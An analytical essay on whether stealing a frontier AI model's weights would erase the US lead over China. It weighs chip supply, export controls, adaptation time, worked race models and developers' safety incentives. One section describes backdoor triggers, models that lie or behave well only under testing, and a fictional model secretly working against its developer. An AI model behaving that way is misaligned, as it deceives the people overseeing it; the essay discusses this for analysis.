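Pay has risen for junior researchers as well as senior ones. Doctoral interns in the core teams at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, according to 华尔街见闻, while two years earlier the average was 10,000 yuan a month. This is fairly good evidence that AI has not yet made junior researchers unnecessary, since it would presumably replace them first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because several Chinese AI companies have recently raised a lot of money and Tencent has started competing for researchers, which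 would push up pay anyway.

High pay now doesn't mean that researchers will be valuable later. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) attributes the highest salaries to companies paying for whatever is currently the tightest bottleneck. A company works out how much it would lose if a rival hired the researcher, and bids accordingly. When the bottleneck moves, the premium disappears, even if the researcher is as good as ever. On this view, an automated researcher could end the salary boom suddenly. 宁 also cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so even very expensive recruiting can leave a company with no more researchers than before.

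The value of research talent may therefore peak just before automation, when people are still needed to build the model that will replace them. Companies seem to be bidding for these people. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) says that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced in July that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead its research on recursive self-improvement.

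A rough calculation shows how large the peak could be. Suppose the leader has 1,000 researchers who are a year away from building an automated researcher, and it hires 100 more. If the pace of research rises with the square root of the labour, as Cotra assumes, they will finish about 17 days sooner. If research then runs ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner expected, those 17 days equal more than five months of progress at the old pace. If the same 100 people join a year later, when the leader has 100,000 AI researchers, they add less than two days of progress over the following year.

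But the leader keeps that advantage only if the rival doesn't steal the model. If the rival steals the weights as soon as they exist, it also gets them 17 days sooner, so the 100 new researchers speed up both countries without adding to the lead. A leader that expects the weights to be stolen would do better to hire 100 people who can protect them.

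## How much of the lead the thief gains

The fourth premise is that a rival with stolen weights would have enough chips to run them and enough time to use them before the leader pulled away. Aschenbrenner thought China had enough of both. But China has far fewer chips than the United States, and it would have to split them between running copies of the stolen model and testing the ideas those copies produce.

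### The gap in models

By most public measures, the best Chinese models are between three and seven months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to reach its score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

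Other measures give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

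By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 describes the gap as "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). However, a small difference in score can amount to a lead of several months. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi scores 337 and the leading American model 368, a difference of about 8% that corresponds to three months.

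These figures all compare public models, but the scenario involves a model that its developer keeps in-house. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the public one. For example, if an American company waits four months before a release and its Chinese rival waits one, the American lead is three months longer than public releases show. In April testimony to a House committee, Chan put the lag at "several months or more", and the public evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

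A roughly constant gap also means China has been moving at about the same pace as the United States. It has kept up with far less compute, partly by copying American methods and training on American models' answers. That becomes harder if the leader stops releasing its best models.

### The gap in chips

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, China's share including these chips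 is perhaps 10%, though the two estimates come from different dates.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. It notes that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Some of that mismatch has a legitimate explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is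 hard to explain unless many of them contain AI chips.

Legal chip sales to China have mattered less than many people feared. When the American government was considering them, Astral Codex Ten cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China. The government allowed sales of one such chip, the H200, in December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since then. One Singapore company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that some ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies.

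China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye expect Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

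Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the shortage quite easily by renting American chips in other countries. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that this remote compute was equivalent to 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American export-control agency, BIS (2026), then issued a rule meant to stop remote access from undermining the limits on shipping chips to China.

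The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading developer uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

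It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Rhodium Group modelled the United States' lead over China in compute under strict enforcement and under a looser policy that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers.

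| American policy | Lead in compute, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

By 2030, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. If the theft happens in 2027 or 2028, when forecasters expect an automated researcher, policy matters more, because China can't build many new chip factories by then. Rhodium Group thinks the outcome will most likely fall between the two policies, since the American government fears Chinese retaliation and keeps changing its advisers.

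Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls on chip exports would only push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that the United States gains more by keeping China dependent on American chips. They also see self-improving AI as an ordinary step in AI development, which, if true, would make a temporary lead in chips less valuable. Astral Codex Ten doubts that selling chips would keep China dependent, since China has long wanted to make its own and could use American chips while it learned how. The argument for controls is even stronger if a theft is likely, because chips would then be the main thing China couldn't copy.

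Rented chips would also be less useful than smuggled ones for running a stolen model. A state that had stolen the weights would be very unlikely to load them onto rented computers in Malaysia, where the data centre's owner or an American agency might notice. It could still move its ordinary AI work abroad to free its own chips for the stolen model, though the November rule makes that harder.

### Why compute would matter most after a theft

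In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt argues that if powerful AI comes soon, the quality of China's own models will matter much less than people think, because China will probably steal better ones. He expects security to improve more slowly than the models at first. He thinks a model that multiplies research labour tenfold would be protected at about SL3 or less and would be easy to steal. A model that beats the top experts at everything might have SL4 protection, but a rival would probably still get it. He expects security to be good enough to prevent theft only for a model far beyond human ability.

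The countries would then differ mainly in compute, adaptation time (how long it takes to put a stolen model to productive use) and how well they used the model. Greenblatt considers compute the most important, because the stolen AI can help with adaptation and use but can't quickly produce more chips. He concludes that export controls need to cover the chips that run models. Controls aimed only at large training runs would do little against a rival that had stolen a finished model.

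Epoch AI gives several reasons to expect a company with a tenth of the compute to fall behind even without automated research. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with less of it tests fewer ideas. It can copy other companies' methods, but they can also copy its methods. Training on a better model's answers might reduce the compute it needs several-fold, but it would need a tenfold reduction to keep up. Even if it learned a new method on the day a rival released a model, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

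With the stolen weights, the thief doesn't have to repeat the training run that produced them, but still needs compute to train the next model and to run the experiments needed to develop it.

Researchers disagree about how much the time needed to run experiments limits automated research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and coding and six for experiments to run. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Those who expect much larger speed-ups reply that better researchers would also shorten the six weeks by choosing more informative experiments, catching errors before running them and learning from small tests what others learn from large ones.

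A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise: the pace of discovery equals labourᵃ × compute¹⁻ᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the better labour can substitute for compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so a is 0.5. Aschenbrenner guesses that a million times the research effort would give ten times the pace, which implies that a is about 0.17.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, falls between them. By September 2027 in that scenario, OpenBrain, the leading American company, runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people. Yet its methods improve only about 50 times as fast, because it is short of compute for experiments. If the company started with 1,000 human researchers, a is about 0.41.

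| Estimate | Growth in labour | Growth in pace | a | Extra labour needed to offset having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1,000,000 times | 10 times | 0.17 | 100,000 times |
| *AI 2027* | 15,000 times | 50 times | 0.41 | about 30 times |
| Cotra | 10 times | 3.2 times | 0.5 | 10 times |

All three are informed guesses, and the formula simplifies them. It treats every slowdown as the result of too little compute, although some of it comes from researchers duplicating each other's work. It also leaves out that the model in *AI 2027* is better than any human researcher, as well as faster. Still, the last column shows how widely the estimates differ. A rival short of chips might make up for it with a large and excellent research staff if Cotra's assumption is right, but could not if Aschenbrenner's is.

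After a theft, though, this disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the rival's new researchers are copies of the model and also need chips. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can run a tenth of the copies and a tenth of the experiments, so the formula gives it a tenth of the leader's pace whatever the value of a. That value determines how fast both sides move, and so how quickly the leader could pull away, but not which side is faster.

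A tenth is probably too low in practice, because the leader's extra copies of the model would partly repeat each other's work and the rival could keep imitating the leader. But the calculation helps explain why a gap that has stayed fairly steady for years might widen after a theft. China has kept up so far by following the leader. A stolen model would help it do more research of its own, where its lack of chips hurts it most.

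The number of chips each side's leading project has matters most, since no country runs all its chips as one laboratory. In *AI 2027*, American companies together have 70% of the world's compute and China has 10%. But the leading American company, OpenBrain, has only 20%, while almost all of China's compute goes to a single company, DeepCent, so OpenBrain has about twice as much compute as DeepCent. Today, China's chips are spread across several competing companies. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. China could narrow the gap between projects considerably by pooling the chips it already has.

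### How long adaptation might take

A thief first has to get the stolen model working with its own chips and software. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can often run the model within days, but they have the developer's code and instructions to work from. A thief may have neither, and a model built for thousands of the newest Nvidia chips may run poorly on a mixture of older Nvidia chips and Huawei chips.

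There is no good published estimate of how long all this would take. It should take less time, Greenblatt notes, as Chinese companies get better at building their own models, because their engineers will already have solved most of the same problems. The stolen model can help with the software, but engineers also need to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves, including which settings matter and which odd results to ignore. Testing software faster doesn't necessarily teach them that.

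The thief would probably need days or weeks to get the model to answer questions. Running it efficiently on tens of thousands of chips to do research productively could easily take a couple of months. The thief would need less time if it had also stolen the developer's code and records.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead when it finishes its automated researcher, and its progress then becomes 5 times as fast. A "normal month" here means the amount of progress either side made in a month before automating its research.

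Without a theft, the leader makes 15 normal months of progress over the next 3 months, and the rival makes 3. The gap grows from 6 normal months to 18 (6 + 15 − 3). If the rival continues at its old speed, it will need another 18 months to reach the point where the leader is at the end of those 3 months.

Suppose the rival steals the model on the day it is finished, takes 2 months to adapt it and then moves at 2.5 times normal speed, half the leader's pace. The theft eliminates the original 6-month gap because the rival now has the same model. But 3 months after the theft, the leader has made another 15 months of progress, measured at normal speed, while the rival has made only 2.5 because it spent 2 of those months adapting the model. The rival is then 12.5 months of normal progress behind, and would need 5 months at its new speed to reach the leader's current position.

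If the rival adapts the model in half a month and then matches the leader's speed, five times the normal rate, it makes 12.5 normal months of progress in the next 2.5 months. It is then 2.5 normal months behind the leader, a gap that takes half a month to cover at that speed.

| Case | Adaptation time | Rival's speed | Gap after 3 months, in normal months | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
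| No theft | – | 1 | 18 | 18 months |
| Slow adaptation, half the leader's speed | 2 months | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 months |
| Quick adaptation, half the leader's speed | 0.5 months | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3.5 months |
| Slow adaptation, equal speed | 2 months | 5 | 10 | 2 months |
| Quick adaptation, equal speed | 0.5 months | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 months |

The lead nearly vanishes only in the last row. In the second row, the gap in progress is twice what it was before the theft, and the rival is still 5 months behind. But 5 months is much less than 18, so the theft greatly reduces the lead even when the leader stays clearly ahead.

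After a theft, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position is (leader's speed ÷ rival's speed − 1) × months since the theft + adaptation time. Each extra month of adaptation adds one month in total, while moving at half the leader's speed adds a month for every month that passes. After a year, the rival in the second row is 14 months behind, and quicker adaptation would have reduced that only to 12.5. This supports Greenblatt's view that compute matters more than adaptation time, although adaptation matters more in the first weeks.

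The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much lead strict enforcement of chip controls would preserve. Suppose China pools all its compute against one American company that has two-sevenths of the American total, as OpenBrain does. In Rhodium Group's second scenario for 2027, the United States has 6 times as much compute as China without strict enforcement, which gives the company 1.7 times as much as its rival. With strict enforcement, the national ratio is 12, and the company has 3.4 times as much. If speed is proportional to compute and adaptation takes 2 months, then 3 months after the theft the rival is about 4 months behind without strict enforcement and about 9 months behind with it. Strict enforcement would therefore preserve about five more months of lead, provided China didn't find new ways around the controls.

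The table assumes constant speeds, but both sides would speed up or slow down as their models improved and new ideas became harder to find. If progress accelerates, an early advantage is worth more than the table shows. If progress runs into limits, the leader reaches them first and the rival catches up. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a company whose research suddenly becomes 100 times as fast. The cost of training a model like GPT-4, which had been halving every year, would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times, over 18 to 37 days, before the improvements ran out. A rival two months behind would be far behind for a few weeks, but might then close much of the gap.

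### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a theft in more detail than Aschenbrenner did. In its scenario, China starts about six months behind, with about 12% of the world's AI compute, much of it older chips that are harder to use. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. So they have to decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance to steal any.

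In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, which triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its methods. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but it chooses what to study only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. It therefore falls short of the automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's argument, and China still needs its own scientists to direct it.

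By August, DeepCent has tested, deployed and retrained the stolen model. It is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six. But it is moving at only half the pace, mainly because it lacks compute, and China expects the gap to grow. With AI, DeepCent improves its methods 10 times as fast as human researchers alone would, while OpenBrain improves its methods 25 times as fast.

| | Before the theft | Six months after |
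|---|---|---|
| How far China is behind | About 6 months | 2 months |
| China's share of the world's AI compute | About 12% | 10% |
| DeepCent's pace compared with OpenBrain's | Not given | About half |

The two-month gap is surprisingly small. In the worked example, a rival that moved at half the leader's pace for six months would be at least six months behind, before counting adaptation time. China does better in the scenario partly because OpenBrain was moving more slowly in the spring. China's spies probably help too, since they keep sending secrets until August, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The scenario therefore combines a theft of weights with a steady leak of methods, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole four-month gain to the stolen weights.

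In the scenario, China also successfully steals weights only once. Dean expects the American government to find out within a month and help OpenBrain protect its later models. This may be too optimistic. Limits on outgoing data work best for very large models, and future models might be smaller or easier to compress. A state that succeeded once would have strong reasons to try again, especially if some of its spies were still in place. OpenBrain has only three main models between January and November 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three. A rival that could steal every new model soon after the leader finished it would never be far behind, however few chips it had.

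*AI 2027* only partly supports the claim that the lead would vanish. In its scenario, China gains four months but stays behind because it is short of chips. These figures fit Greenblatt's argument well, but they are the forecasters' guesses and can't confirm it.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it, while the developer keeps improving the original. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is updating Agent-2's weights every day when China steals them in February. By March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which does all the company's coding. In August, China is still working mainly with a descendant of Agent-2. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, and each copy is better at AI research than any human.

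A stolen model goes out of date sooner when the leader's research is faster. If the leader works at 5 times normal speed and the thief needs 2 months to adapt the model, the leader makes 10 months of normal progress before the thief can use it. A thief that was 6 months behind before the theft would then start its research 10 months behind, measured in months of normal progress. The theft still helps the thief, because its research now moves faster and the leader would have pulled further ahead anyway.

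Stealing one of today's models would be worth little. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of publicly downloadable models for only 64 days, by Raschka's measure. Stealing it before its release would have gained the thief a little more time. A model that can automate AI research would lose its lead in the same way, but the thief could use it in the meantime to build its successor.

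This gives a thief a reason to steal repeatedly, or to wait for a model good enough to improve itself. Waiting is risky because security may improve, and the right moment to steal is hard to judge even from inside the company.

### Whether the thief could trust it

A thief would also have to decide how much to rely on a model that a rival had trained. The model might contain a hidden trigger, a word or situation that makes it behave differently, perhaps by writing subtly flawed code. A developer that expected a theft might plant such a trigger, but its own best model would then have a dangerous flaw.

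The model could also be misaligned, with goals its developer didn't intend, even if nobody has tampered with it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers see Agent-3 lie less often during training, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work. A later model, Agent-4, secretly works against the company. OpenBrain's tests show that the company's training methods probably wouldn't fix a hostile model, and that its staff might not notice one.

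A thief would find such problems even harder to detect. OpenBrain has the training records, earlier versions to compare and staff who have watched the model develop, while DeepCent has only the finished weights and whatever documents its spies have collected. DeepCent can retrain the model to follow its orders, but the model may learn to behave well only when it is being tested.

Distrust of the stolen model would slow the thief down. If it spent an extra month testing the model, it would fall another month behind, equal to 5 months of normal progress if the leader were moving at 5 times normal speed. It could instead start at once and use the model only for work it could check, but it would then lose much of the benefit. In *AI 2027*, a huge workforce of superhuman coders makes methods improve only 4 times as fast as normal, while models that also do the rest of the research eventually make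 them improve 50 times as fast.

However, a Chinese developer only a few months behind would have fairly good models of its own. It could use them to review the code the stolen model writes and repeat some of its experiments, much as OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to monitor Agent-3. These checks would probably soon catch ordinary errors and clumsy sabotage, so distrust seems more likely to delay the thief by weeks than to stop it from using the model. A well-hidden trigger is harder to deal with, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and by then the model may have helped build several successors.

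## Whether fear of theft makes developers cut safety steps

The fifth premise is that even a thief that stays months behind could make AI more dangerous, if the developer it stole from takes less care to stay ahead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all".

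### How much safety a lead buys

Aschenbrenner thought a leader could use its lead to pause for about six months, or to move a large share of its compute from building better models to alignment research. A pause shrinks the lead by a month for every month it lasts, because the rival keeps working. After a six-month pause, a leader that had been six months ahead would be level with its rival, and one whose lead a theft had cut to five months or less would be behind.

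Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to give a rough idea of what such a pause is worth. The model follows AI from when it automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over those months, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treated as the upper end of a range. In the model, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%.

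The table below applies that 8% to leads of different lengths. The figures are for a leader that uses its whole lead for one early pause, and they exclude any danger during the pause.

| Lead spent on a pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% |
| 2 months | 69% |
| 6 months | 56% |
| 12 months | 39% |
| 24 months | 16% |

On these numbers Aschenbrenner is roughly right, since a month or two helps slightly and a year or two helps a great deal. But the table only weakly supports him, because Gan chose the 8% so that a 12-month pause would bring the risk down to about 40%, which was the AI Futures Project's judgement. Anyone who expects less from a pause would get a table in which the risk falls less as the pause gets longer. One reason to expect less, described in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), is that alignment researchers may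 learn most from studying more capable models, which a pause would delay.

A lead also does nothing for safety unless the leader uses the extra time for safety steps. If a company would have gone at full speed even with a two-year lead, losing that lead to theft would not make it cut any more safety steps.

### Why a smaller lead could mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why a leader might take less care as its lead shrinks. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers its score by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

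Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking is better when

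s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is at most D/e. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

| Capability lead, D | Leader's safety if e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With e at 0.5, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. If the leader stayed at 0.8, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.7. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for holding back. The leader would respond by cutting its own safety, and the follower would undercut it again, until the leader reached 0.2, where overtaking and holding back are both worth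 0.1 to the follower.

This supports Aschenbrenner's general point, although safety falls in proportion as the lead shrinks, rather than vanishing at a particular lead length. A leader with more lead than it needs can lose some of it without any effect. With e at 0.25, for example, the lead can shrink from 0.5 to 0.25.

Enmity (e) matters as much as the lead. Aschenbrenner believes that the survival of the free world depends on who wins, and someone who believes that has an e close to 1. In the model, this halves the leader's safety compared with an e of 0.5, even if nobody steals anything.

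### Known, unnoticed and feared thefts

The calculation above assumes that both teams know how far apart they are. This assumption fits a theft the leader has discovered, if the leader can also judge what the thief can do with the model. A leader that knew the thief was short of chips might reasonably conclude that it still had several months to spare.

A leader that hasn't noticed the theft can't react to it. In the example with e at 0.5, it keeps its safety level at 0.8 because it believes its lead is still 0.4. The thief overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30%, compared with 80% if the leader finds out. Even the leader is better off not knowing, because a roughly 70% chance that the thief succeeds is worth about 0.35 to it (0.7 × 0.5), while winning at a safety level of 0.2 is worth only 0.2.

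This odd result depends on the thief knowing how careful the leader is and taking no more risk than it needs to win. It also depends on the leader's values. If e is 1, the leader gets nothing from the thief's success and would much rather know about the theft. For an American government that sees Chinese superintelligence as a catastrophe, the worst case may be pausing for six months, confident of its lead, while a rival two weeks behind keeps going.

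Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's weights, so what matters now is how the leader responds to the fear of theft. That fear could make a developer hurry, either to finish before a thief gets in or because it suspects a thief already has a copy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

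Fear of a future theft is a poor reason to hurry, because a rival that relies on stealing has less to take if the leader slows down. This changes once the rival has a model that can automate AI research, since it can then make progress while the leader pauses. A developer therefore has a much stronger reason to cut safety steps if it knows a rival has already stolen such a model than if it only expects a theft.

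A developer can't easily tell whether its model has been stolen, since even very good security can't prove that nobody has taken the weights. A suspicion of theft could therefore affect a company for years, whether or not the theft happened.

### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams with more information could be more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

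| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, capabilities anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when a small cut in safety would let it win. Letting teams know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes the race more dangerous in the first row but safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile and precautions slow a team more relative to how much skill speeds it up.

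A theft reveals a lot about how capable each side's AI is. The thief can test exactly how good the leader's model is, and a leader that discovers the theft learns that its rival now has a model at least that good.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified the finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months on superintelligence could be decisive, so more information would make the kind of race he describes more dangerous.

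Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) when a state that is behind its rival will use a risky technology. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state takes that risk only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close behind, it skips safety steps to get ahead, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up fully.

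This suggests that a theft is most dangerous when it closes only part of the gap. Without a theft, a leader with an automated researcher might pull so far ahead that China would have little to gain from taking risks. With stolen weights but too few chips, China would be close enough to have a chance of catching up, but only by taking risks. Partly closing the gap seems to be the most likely result of a theft, given how much less compute China has.

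A tie doesn't have to lead to a race either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Under pacing, firms that are level pause to let safety catch up, unless their capabilities are already too far ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, what happens after a theft depends a good deal on whether both governments believe the danger is real.

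### Whether an insecure lead is worth racing for

A developer that leads the race and expects its model to be stolen also has a reason to slow down. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American project to build superintelligence could defeat its own purpose, because its research would help adversaries keep pace. If the project kept its secrets, those adversaries might attack it instead.

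One of their examples shows why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it develops it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

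Theft could reverse that choice. Suppose that if the United States keeps control of its system, China has some chance x of stealing it and bringing about the outcome the United States fears. The total risk of going ahead is then 10% + 90% × x, which is more than 20% if x is above about 11%. Security specialists think a determined state would probably get the weights, so x could easily be higher than that, though a theft would not always lead to Chinese dominance.

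Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by comparing payoffs. They argue that the decisive advantage supporters of racing expect the winner to gain probably requires a large lead, which is hard to build when competitors can steal the model or sabotage the project. They also think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They stress that only the ranking of their payoff numbers matters.

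| Outcome for one country | Value according to supporters of racing | Value after both objections |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of values, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in their numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0).

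Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race whenever the country does, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice if that chance is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

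Gan gets a related result for companies. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Constant, immediate theft would have part of the same effect, since the leader would have nothing to gain from being first. But the thief would get the leader's discoveries while keeping its own secret, so the leader would still have reason to fear being overtaken.

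These arguments are good reasons for a leader not to race for a lead it can't protect, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do. A company that earns money from each new model may care little that its lead over China is temporary, and a government may not accept that its secrets are insecure. The arguments also apply mainly before the theft, because once a rival has an automated researcher, the leader can no longer prevent a race by declining to build one.

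### Which safety steps would go first

Some safety steps delay a developer too little to be worth cutting. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, put the cost of routine safety work at about 1%. If this work also slows a developer by 1%, the developer loses less than four days a year. A six-month pause would cause a delay about fifty times as long. Even if a rival were only two weeks behind, a developer would gain very little by dropping its routine tests.

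The race model leads to the same conclusion with one change. Armstrong and colleagues assume that going from no safety to complete safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by k units instead, the same steps as before show that the leader can keep its safety level at D/(k × e). With a lead of 0.1 and e at 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2 if k is 1, but complete safety if k is 0.2 or less. A theft is therefore a much greater threat to precautions that reduce capability a lot than to those that reduce it a little.

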